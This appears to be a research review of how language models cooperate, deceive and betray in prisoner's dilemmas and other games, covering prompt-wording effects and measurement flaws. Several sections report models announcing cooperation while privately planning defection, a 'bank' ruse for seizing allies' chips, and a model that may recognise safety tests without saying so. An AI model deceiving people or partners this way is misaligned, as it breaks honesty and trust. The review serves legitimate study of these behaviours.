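It often does, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and on what the story changes. Two prompts can list the same points and still pose different problems. One may only rename the moves. Another may add outsiders who get hurt, tell the player what to aim for, say who the partner is, or threaten to remove a player who falls too far behind. (The language of the prompt and the player's assigned character matter too, as the payoff-scaling experiments showed.)

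### Familiar names for the moves

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tests whether models follow the payoffs or the names of the moves. In the usual version, two prisoners who cooperate serve 1 year each, and two who defect serve 3 years each. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 5 years. In the swapped version, the moves called "cooperate" and "defect" trade consequences. The dilemma is the same, so a model that cooperates in the usual version should switch to the move called "defect" if it follows the payoffs.

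Ong asked GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, both now old, for their first move in a repeated game, 20 times per version. The table shows how often they defected when that move was called "defect" and when it was called "Y".

| Wording | Model | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the prisoner's dilemma | GPT-4o | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | Mistral-Nemo | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Prompt doesn't name the game | GPT-4o | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% |
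| | Mistral-Nemo | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Moves called X and Y | GPT-4o | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% |
| | Mistral-Nemo | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", even after the swap made it the move that exploits the partner. An experimenter who scored moves by name rather than by payoff would then record full defection as full cooperation. The choice was defensible, since it was now the better move for a selfish player in any single round. But the models justified it as the opening move of tit-for-tat, so they had evidently not noticed the swap.

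When the game had no name, reasoning made GPT-4o less responsive to the swap. GPT-4o recognised the prisoner's dilemma anyway and got some of the payoffs wrong. The version with letters also replaced prison terms with money, so the names of the moves may not explain all of the improvement. A prompt that names the prisoner's dilemma and makes the last round count five times as much could lead to a similar error if the model recalls the standard game and overlooks the multiplier.

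*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models. Two copies of a model played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Every prompt gave the number of rounds and told the players to maximise their own total. The canonical prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. The moralised prompt left the name out and offered a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". A third prompt described cooperation as safer and defection as riskier, although a defector always got at least 1 point and a cooperator could get nothing.

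The payoffs were identical in all three versions. The table shows the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, with 30 games per version. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers turned a two-sentence description of the player as a strategic participant into a bulleted list.

| Model | Moralised instead of canonical | Risk instead of canonical | List instead of sentences |
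|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 | +4.7 | −75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3 | −77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 | −35.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 | −6.7 | −1.3 |

Moral wording clearly changed only one model's behaviour by more than a few points. Gemini's first two changes could be due to chance. The layout of the player's description mattered far more for three of the four models. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time when the description was written as two sentences, and 23 per cent when a list said nearly the same thing. Moral wording raised its cooperation by 19 points in a test that also used the two sentences. That rise can't have started from 98 per cent, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

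This makes it risky to attribute a difference in results to the story when the two prompts also differ in layout. The wording results are also averages over ten rounds, so they don't show whether "exploit" made GPT-5.2 defect less at the end or only earlier.

### Stories with contracts and victims

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) changed much more than the names. Its test, MoralSim, places a two-player prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game in three business stories and compares each with a neutral version. In the contractual reporting story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the privacy story, two rival language model developers can defect by training on users' private data in the prisoner's dilemma, or by underpaying into a privacy protection fund in the public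 goods game. In the green production story, two makers of a cleaning product sold as environmentally safe can likewise use a cheaper, harmful formula or underpay for a shared plant that makes the product safe.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs in every story. With 88 customers in a month, two companies that behave well earn 44 each. If only one cheats, it earns 66 and the other earns 22. If both cheat, they earn 30 each. Taking turns to cheat would also average 44, so the game narrowly fails the second condition for a repeated dilemma, which is that mutual cooperation must earn more than taking turns. The stories also add harm that the payoffs leave out, either to users' privacy or to the environment. A model that takes this harm into account faces a different choice in each story, even though its own payoffs are the same.

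In the public goods stories, the pool pays back only what the players put in. If one company contributes 93 and the other nothing, each gets back 46.5. The multiplier is therefore 1, so contributing doesn't raise the players' combined payoff and the game isn't a social dilemma. The stories instead test whether a model will honour a contract or protect outsiders at its own expense. The text of the neutral version is in the published code but not in the paper, so the printed prompts don't show whether its pool had the same multiplier.

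Each of nine models played against a partner that always cooperated and one that always defected, with and without a risk of bankruptcy, in five runs of each combination. The prompts did not specify a goal or a final month. In the table, the cooperation rate before each arrow is for the neutral version, and the rate after it is the average over the three stories. The figures for the separate games are averages of the paper's detailed results.

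| Model | Both games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33% → 76% | 34% → 57% | 32% → 95% |
| GPT-4o | 20% → 68% | 8% → 50% | 32% → 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% → 56% | 21% → 38% | 47% → 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% → 49% | 16% → 24% | 24% → 73% |
| o3-mini | 20% → 47% | 33% → 16% | 7% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% → 30% | 2% → 5% | 34% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% → 23% | 9% → 13% | 3% → 33% |
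| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% → 15% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% → 8% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 15% |

Backmann and colleagues report that every model cooperated more with a moral story when the results of both games are combined. Most of the increase came from the public goods game, where average cooperation rose by 40 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average rose by only 9 points, and o3-mini's cooperation rate halved. The evidence that a moral story makes models cooperate in a true dilemma is therefore much weaker than it appears from the combined figures, and it comes largely from the two GPT-4o models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

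The stories also changed which partners the models cooperated with. These are the averages for the nine models in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Story | Partner always cooperated | Partner always defected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15% | 12% |
| Privacy protection | 17% | 21% |
| Green production | 25% | 24% |
| Contractual reporting | 40% | 11% |

A contract made models more faithful only to partners who kept it. In the other two stories, the models treated partners much the same however they behaved, which makes some sense, because a rival's misconduct doesn't justify harming users or the environment. For example, when bankruptcy wasn't a risk, GPT-4o kept using the safe formula 80 per cent of the time against a rival that never used it.

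Backmann and colleagues note that the contract story produced the most cooperation overall, even though cheating there hurts only the other player. They suggest that models treat a business partner better than a competitor. The signed commitment could explain the result equally well, since only this story includes one.

Each combination was run only five times, so single results are unreliable. GPT-4o's 40 per cent cooperation rate against a cooperative rival in the privacy story seems to come from two runs in which it always cooperated and three in which it never did. Backmann and colleagues also reworded two of their prompts in three ways each and found average changes of under 2 percentage points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. This is only partly reassuring, because in three of the four cases they tested, the original rate was already at or near 0 or 100 per cent, where the effect of a small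 change in wording is least likely to show.

### The threat of elimination

Half of the MoralSim runs added a rule that a company earning less than 20 in any month goes bankrupt, which ends the game. The rule changes the payoffs, even though the monthly table stays the same. An exploited company keeps a quarter of the customers, so in any month with fewer than 80 customers it would go bankrupt and lose all its future income.

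The risk of bankruptcy lowered average cooperation from 28 to 17 per cent in the moral versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and from 66 to 54 per cent in the public goods game. Some models changed far more. In the privacy story with a cooperative rival, Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected users' privacy in every month without the risk and in 2 per cent of months with it. Under the contract, o3-mini went from always reporting honestly to never doing so. Neither partner ever cheated, so these models were guarding against a betrayal that never happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated slightly more in the prisoner's dilemma when they could go bankrupt, though both rarely cooperated without that risk.

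When the last round is worth more, betrayal also hurts the betrayed player more, but that player still keeps what it has earned. If the story around that round implies that the loser is ruined, a model has another reason to defect first.

### High stakes described in words

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories with much higher stakes. GPT-5.1 turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, of which 490 are prisoner's dilemmas. In one of these, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. The model being tested acts as an adviser and recommends an action to each side separately, only once, so the test has no equivalent of a last round.

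On average, the 15 models recommended cooperation to both sides in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma cases and defection to both in 32 per cent. The share of individual recommendations that were cooperative must therefore be somewhat higher than 47 per cent, at up to about 57 per cent. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 recommending cooperation to both sides in 98 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 84, GPT-5.2 in 59, Gemini 3 Pro in 9 and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2.

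Cobben and colleagues then showed 14 of the models only the payoffs, without the stories, and labelled the actions A and B. Joint cooperation fell from 50 to 3 per cent on average. It fell from 98 per cent to zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 59 per cent to zero for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o had the highest remaining rate, at 29 per cent. Keeping the story and adding the numerical payoffs had a smaller effect, lowering the share of best joint outcomes by about 11 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

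The story and the bare table rank the outcomes in the same way, but the weapons scenario also mentions accidental escalation, moral costs and a frightened public. A model that recommends restraint may be weighing these, so the comparison doesn't show whether the story makes models less selfish or gives them more to care about. It does suggest caution in interpreting the behavior of the newer models that defected almost every time in Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games, since those games were also presented as bare payoffs.

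Models might also cooperate in a dramatic scenario because they recognise it as a safety test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this, and it found signs in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can notice a test without writing that down.

Some additions to the prompt also had large effects. Telling the players that a trusted mediator recommended a particular action raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all six types of game in the benchmark. The increase may show little more than a willingness to follow advice, because the added sentence names the action to take.

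### Stated goals and a partner with the same name

An instruction about goals changes what a model should do without changing the points in the game. If a model is told to serve the group, its partner's points count too, and the dilemma may disappear. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) combined such instructions with information about the partner. Pairs of models played a 20-round public goods game, with 10 points each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. The prompt told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing a model with its own name. The second claim was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B.

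The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it believed the partner shared its name. The columns separate games where both players were told to prioritise collective welfare, where neither was given a goal, and where both were told to maximise their own payoff. The second experiment used reworded prompts that no longer repeated the partner's name every round and didn't ask for reasons.

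| Model | First: collective | First: no goal | First: selfish | Second: collective | Second: no goal | Second: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, the shared name made selfish players contribute more and players with a collective goal contribute less. The payoffs didn't change, but a selfish player has a reason to treat a copy differently. If the copy will choose whatever the player chooses, contributing everything earns each of them 16 points a round instead of 10. Some models remarked that the two players had similar reasoning abilities. That incentive can't explain why players with a collective goal contributed less.

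Most of the differences shrank to less than a point in the second experiment, and some reversed, which suggests that much of the effect came from the prompt. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had occasionally commented on being reminded again whom it was playing, and the repetition may have made it suspicious. As with the group labels in Chen's experiments, the effect of a name depended on the rest of the prompt.

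A third experiment used groups of four real copies. With a collective goal, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told the others were copies, the opposite of the first result. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

The models knew that there would be 20 rounds, so these games also show whether a stated goal can prevent defection at the end. It didn't for Llama 4, which always defected in the last round of the second experiment, even when instructed to prioritise mutual benefit. Qwen3 took advantage of the last round in the first experiment but not consistently in the second.

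### Illustration: one weighted game, three stories

No published experiment appears to combine such stories with a more valuable last round, so the following case only illustrates what we would expect from the evidence. It uses the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, all multiplied by five in round 10. Each prompt lists the same payoffs.

| | Neutral exercise | Business partnership | Military truce |
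|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Choose J | Report all revenue | Keep troops behind the line |
| Defect | Choose F | Hide revenue | Advance |
| Why round 10 counts fivefold | The rules say so | It is the peak season | A mountain pass opens |
| What follows round 10 | Nothing | Both firms close | Peacekeepers take over the border |

The explicit ending in the last row is easy to forget. Firms and neighbouring countries normally go on dealing with each other, so a model could reasonably cooperate in month 10 to protect a relationship that the prompt never said was over. Without an explicit ending, the two stories would leave open whether the game continues after round 10, and that alone might explain any extra cooperation in that round.

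Models that cooperate because of what a story describes should defect most often in the neutral exercise. But Claude Opus 4.5's cooperation fell from 98 per cent to zero in a one-off game. Over ten rounds, even a selfish model has reason to cooperate early, so the difference between the neutral exercise and the stories should be clearest in round 10.

MoralSim suggests that models in the partnership would cooperate more with a partner who has been honest and rarely forgive one who hasn't. With a cooperative partner, it found a 25-point gap between the contract and neutral versions, but it tested older models that weren't given a goal or told when the game would end. Telling models to maximise points could shrink the gap, and Llama 4's behaviour suggests that some models would still defect in the last month.

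The models should differ most in the truce story. In the weapons scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 advised limits and Grok 4.1 Fast advised acceleration, and their overall rates were nearly as far apart as possible. Including the points in the prompt would probably reduce cooperation compared with a story told only in words. If the prompt also said that a betrayed country would be conquered, the truce's payoffs would no longer match those in the other two stories, and the bankruptcy results suggest that models would defect more from the first week.

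Whether the multiplier has a different effect in each story depends on how a model weighs harm against points. If the model gives the harm of hiding revenue a fixed weight, a fivefold gain in month 10 may outweigh it. If the weight is proportional to the partner's loss, it also grows fivefold, and the multiplier gives the model no new reason to cheat.

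## Do models promise cooperation and then betray?

Models often announce one move and then make another, although this isn't always a betrayal. Most of the evidence comes from games with no known last round, so it shows more about how readily models break their word than about what they would do when the last round pays most.

Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in last rounds without communicating with its partner. When players can talk, a player who means to defect can also try to keep the partner cooperating by promising to cooperate. In the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector scores 5 if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner also defects. Persuading the partner to cooperate therefore gains the defector 4 points in an ordinary round and 20 in a last round that counts fivefold. The defector loses no points by making the promise, and the partner can't retaliate after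 the last round.

The partner therefore has little reason to believe a promise to cooperate in the last round. A player who means to cooperate also gains from being believed (15 points instead of 0), so honest and dishonest players would send the same message. A purely selfish partner would defect whether or not it believed the promise, so the promise can only sway someone like a conditional cooperator. A contract like those Tewolde and colleagues tested could back the promise with a payment.

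People who promise to cooperate usually do. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with chat, participants kept 94 to 98 per cent of their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish.

A player that writes "I will cooperate in round 10" and then defects in that round has broken a promise. It also lied if it had already decided to defect when it wrote the message, but not if it changed its mind afterwards. A player that writes only that it values the partnership has not promised to cooperate, so it can betray its partner without breaking a promise.

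### Plans, announcements and actions

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what models planned, announced and did. Groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, every player first wrote a private plan, including what it would say in public. The players then announced their moves one after another, and finally chose their real moves. After seeing what everyone had done, they rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the next round's prompt included those ratings.

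GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six games:

- In the **diner's dilemma**, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish always gains a player 3.8 points, but everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one.
- In the **public goods game**, each player has 5 tokens and the pool multiplier is 1.5.
- In the **El Farol bar game**, going to the bar pays 10 if at most two of the five go and −5 if more do. Staying at home pays 0.
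- In the **tragedy of the commons**, each player catches up to 5 fish, and all get nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- In the **volunteer's dilemma**, volunteers get 0. The others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does.
- In the **weakest-link game**, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own.

Only the first two games are social dilemmas, because in the other four a player's best choice depends on what the others do. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which a player did not make the move it had announced, when all five players were copies of one model. The figure in brackets is the percentage of decisions in which the player had also planned to announce one move and make another.

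| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97 (97) | 27 (26) | 98 (98) |
| Public goods | 26 (24) | 20 (18) | 88 (83) |
| El Farol bar | 49 (16) | 37 (27) | 99 (99) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74 (40) | 54 (48) | 10 (3) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29 (1) | 62 (28) | 66 (57) |
| Weakest link | 15 (12) | 0 (0) | 25 (19) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. About four-fifths of all broken announcements were premeditated in this sense, and the share was 97 per cent in the two social dilemmas. Shi and colleagues mention GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma as the exception, but premeditated breaks were also a minority for GPT-5.2 in the bar game, Claude in the volunteer's dilemma and Llama in the tragedy of the commons.

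The design may have encouraged premeditation. The first prompt has separate questions about what the model will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two can differ. The last prompt repeats the model's plan just before the model acts. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

### Broken announcements without betrayal

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke almost every announcement in the diner's dilemma, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. This fooled nobody, as their average trust in each other was 1.2 out of 5. Each earned 2 points a round, the same as if they had all truthfully announced the expensive dish. The Llama players announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which earned them nearly 3 points each. Llama was the least honest model in the game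 by this measure, but its players hardly ever betrayed each other.

A model can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. The next table shows the public goods game from the first round to the tenth, with average contributions calculated from the published payoffs.

| Model | Broken announcements, round 1 → 10 | Tokens contributed (of 5), round 1 → 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 5% | 0.2 → 0.1 |
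| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% → 8% | 0 → 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% → 90% | 2.0 → 0.4 |

GPT-5.2 contributed almost nothing throughout, but it stopped falsely announcing that it would contribute. Claude also began with false announcements, but by the end it was contributing more than 40% of its tokens and its announcements were mostly accurate. Llama kept breaking its promises while its contributions fell.

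Players in groups that mixed models often earned unequal amounts from the first round. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama player among four Claude players earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude players earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other two models don't. That conclusion doesn't fit the result for a group of two Llama players and three GPT-5.2 players, in which the Llama players earned 4.38 points each and the GPT-5.2 players earned 1.53.

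The prompts never mentioned that there would be ten rounds, so the models couldn't save a lie for the last one.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of one-off games, found that nine models departed from public announcements in about 57 per cent of scenarios. Most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models hadn't chosen them.

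### A friendly tone until round 10

An example with a known ending comes from Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, a set of 24 games that also scores players' stated reasons and messages. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1. Both knew the length of the game and could send a short message before each move. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 judged its reasons and messages, with these results on a scale of 0 to 100:

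| Measure | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others in its reasons | 88 | 71 | 28 |
| Self-interest in its reasons | 34 | 63 | 94 |
| Cooperative tone of its messages | 91 | 86 | 61 |
| Strength of its commitments | 79 | 55 | 22 |

Kimi's tone stayed friendly while its commitments weakened. According to Xie and colleagues, it avoided any clear commitment about the final round, so its betrayal followed a vague assurance. The rise in its self-interest scores suggests that the defection wasn't a sudden impulse, but the scores don't show when Kimi decided to defect.

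Another example from the benchmark does contain a broken promise. A player wrote "I will keep cooperating to the end" in round 9, then defected in round 10.

These are single episodes that Xie and colleagues picked as illustrations, and they don't show how often models behave this way. The full benchmark covers 11 models and 50 people, with 50 episodes for each pairing of a model with an opponent. These are some of its scores for the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

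| Player | Behaviour | Reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 | 93 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 94 | 96 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 92 | 97 | 72 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 84 | 81 | 77 |
| People | 86 | 82 | 89 |

Several reasoning models scored much higher for reasoning than for communication. This gap doesn't show that they lied, because the communication score combines how well a player's words match its actions, its style, and how much its messages achieve. The published scores don't include a rate of broken last-round promises. Xie and colleagues conclude that people are markedly more consistent than models across the three scores, but in this game Claude Opus 4.5's scores are closer together than people's.

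*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) measured final-round cooperation in repeated games with different kinds of message. GPT-4o's cooperation held up better when players could write in ordinary language than when they could send only numbers, whereas DeepSeek-V3's survived numerical messages but broke down when players could write freely. Letting players write freely therefore doesn't reliably sustain cooperation at the end of a game, but these cooperation rates don't show whether any player had promised to cooperate.

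### A game that requires betrayal

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players need allies to survive, but nobody can win without eventually betraying them. In a January 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B made 15,736 decisions over 162 games.

Gemini's win rate rose from 9 per cent in short games with three chips to 90 per cent in longer games with seven, while GPT-OSS's fell from 67 per cent to 10 per cent. Gemini often offered to hold its allies' chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them. Once it had the advantage, it declared the bank closed.

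No model could have won without betraying someone, so the results show how well each model can deceive when the rules require it, but not how inclined it is to deceive when it has a choice. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, doesn't force anyone to betray a partner.

In the experiment, a model's private notes contradicted its public messages in 107 cases. GPT-OSS never used the private notes, so this count excludes any lies it told.

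In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, the alliance bank never appeared, and the players talked about a "rotation protocol" for taking turns, so Gemini's tactics seem to depend on its opponents. Each copy won roughly 25 per cent of the games, but this is weaker evidence of fair play, because the four win rates must average 25 per cent if every game has a winner.

### Permission to deceive

Tirapongprasert and colleagues left players freer to choose whether to deceive in their games with Gemma 3 12B. They gave each player one of three characters. A neutral player cared only about its own payoff, while a benevolent one cared about its partner as much as itself and didn't wish to deceive. A deceptive player was self-interested and could "consider how to mislead or deceive" its opponent if that served its interests.

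In the prisoner's dilemma, neutral players broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent players broke none, and deceptive players broke 84 per cent. The paper describes the deceptive players as instructed to deceive, but the prompt only permitted them to. Under the prompt, each round had a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another, so these players didn't know which round would be the last either.

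Lying didn't help players score more in this game. Deceptive players earned 1.69 points a round against neutral players, while neutral players earned 2.33 against each other. Honest players used the messages more effectively. After both players had defected, a neutral player's chance of returning to cooperation rose from 9 per cent without messages to 22 per cent with them, because players could explain what they meant to do next.

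Lying did benefit deceptive players in a four-player game in which players either harvested apples or cleaned up the waste that stopped apples from growing. A deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 points a round without messages and 7.1 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4 each. Deceptive players had pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. As with free-riders in other group games, the victims couldn't punish the liar without hurting everyone. Victims also can't retaliate after the last round of a two-player game, so the losses that liars suffered in other games don't guarantee honesty in that round.

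Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs of an intention to lie. They compared promises that deceptive players broke on purpose with promises broken only because the program had reversed their move. The wording of the players' private reasoning didn't distinguish the two cases, but the model's internal activity did so perfectly. This is limited evidence of a hidden plan, because only 25 of the 1,261 cases were accidental and the measurement was taken as the model stated its move, so it may reflect the choice itself rather than an earlier intention.

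### What counts as a betrayal

*Interactive Benchmarks* reports a "betrayal rate" for a repeated trust game in which players cannot send messages and so have no promises to break. The paper describes the rate as how often a model defects when its opponent cooperated "in the last round". The formula counts defections in round t after the opponent cooperated in round t − 1, so "last" means the previous round, not the final round of the game. The game ends at random.

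It can also blame the wrong player. One of the published matches between Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 went as follows, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rounds 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | C | D | D | D |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | D | C | D | D |

DeepSeek defected in round 1 while Gemini cooperated, but the formula ignores that move because it starts counting in round 2. DeepSeek then cooperated after Gemini's only cooperative move, so its betrayal rate is zero. Gemini defected in round 3 after DeepSeek's only cooperative move, so its rate is 100 per cent.

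The same formula would understate a betrayal saved for a last round that pays more. A player who cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has a betrayal rate of one in nine, or 11 per cent. If the last round pays five times as much and rounds are weighted by what they pay, the rate rises to 38 per cent.

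## What does a cooperation rate reveal about strategic reasoning?

A cooperation rate reveals little on its own, because players can have the same rate for different reasons. A model that cooperates in the first nine of ten rounds may have planned to betray its partner at the end, or it may associate last rounds with defection. A model that cooperates in all ten may value cooperation, or it may have overlooked that the game was ending. Raising the payoffs of the last round distinguishes between some of these explanations.

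The table covers a ten-round game of known length with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The partner cooperates until the model defects, but the model isn't told this.

| Cause of the model's choices | Equal weights | Last round counts fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preference for cooperating | Cooperates in all ten rounds | No change |
| Copying the partner without looking ahead | Cooperates in all ten rounds | No change |
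| Reputation building | Cooperates early, defects at the end | Cooperates more in the early rounds, still defects in the last |
| Learned cue that last rounds mean defection | Defects only in round 10 | No change |
| Full backward induction | Defects throughout | No change |
| Unconditional defection | Defects throughout | No change |
| Obedience to the prompt | Does what the wording suggests | No change unless the wording changes |
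| Misread payoff table | No clear pattern | May change in either direction |

Each of the three patterns that Affonso found in last rounds fits at least two of these causes. Terminal cooperators may prefer to cooperate or may not look ahead. Exploiters may be protecting a reputation or following a cue. Models that hardly ever cooperate may have reasoned backward from the last round or may defect in any game.

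The first row assumes a preference for cooperating strong enough to outweigh any gain from defecting. Higher stakes could outweigh a weaker preference, so a drop in last-round cooperation doesn't prove that the earlier cooperation was calculated.

### Words and learned cues

Some models have cooperated because of how the moves were labeled. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had older Llama and Qwen models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. When the models had to answer without reasoning, the three larger ones cooperated in every round. They kept cooperating when the experimenters removed the game's name or rescaled its payoffs, but the pattern disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". Ong also found that familiar names could override the payoffs.

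The models didn't show strong strategic reasoning with neutral labels either. In 48 games with random payoffs, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent and Llama-3-70B in none. A model can therefore stop cooperating when the wording changes, even if it hasn't worked out that defection earns a higher payoff.

Models can also pick up a rule about last rounds. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) had agents play a series of games, starting with a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In round 3, one agent noted that its partner had cooperated twice and that no rounds remained, and chose to defect. The paper credits it with a "sophisticated understanding of backward induction", but the agent reasoned only about the last round and didn't work back to rounds 2 and 1. Another agent took a lesson about fragile cooperation from a six-round public goods game and misapplied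 it in a ten-round game where players could punish free-riders. By contrast, the Qwen 2.5 models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* responded to the type of ending but not to the last round itself.

### Missing answers that counted as defections

The experimenter's software can also produce a misleading rate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* corrects the first version of their study, in which seven models played 1,855 games. That version described a repeated prisoner's dilemma of random length with an upper limit that the players knew. But no prompt had mentioned a limit, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their comparison with backward induction.

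Another error made Kimi K2 look like a skilled strategist. The program allowed 1,024 tokens per reply. Kimi often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the program recorded each empty reply as a defection. Empty replies made up 1,498 of its 1,920 moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The first version had credited Kimi with "strategic defection timing", and the false defections also gave it high scores against cooperative opponents. Across all records, cooperation seemed to decline to 76 per cent, but among valid replies it fell by only about 5 points.

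The study's auction had the same flaw. The program replaced unusable bids with the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer looked like a perfect bidder. Such errors are most likely to affect reasoning models because they write the most before answering. When comparing them with ordinary models, readers could easily mistake the missing answers for an effect of reasoning on cooperation.

The valid replies contain little evidence of equilibrium reasoning. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a fixed tendency to bluff predicted a model's new choices at least as well as any equilibrium theory they tried. That tendency also depended on the instructions. When they replaced the story with a formal or minimal description, GPT-4o Mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 per cent to between 65 and 67 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59 per cent.

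### Similar averages from different players

A group of models can resemble a group of people on average without containing similar individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open models. Each round, every player in a network chose one move to play against all its neighbours. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each pair of neighbours, two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, who earned 0, and two defectors earned 0 each. Defecting against a defector therefore earned no more than cooperating, so this dilemma is weaker than the one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

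The nine models cooperated at very different rates. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a Llama 4 model for the main comparison because it came closest to people on the grid, so part of its agreement with people comes from that selection. The table gives average cooperation and, in brackets, the standard deviation of individual rates in percentage points.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
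| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

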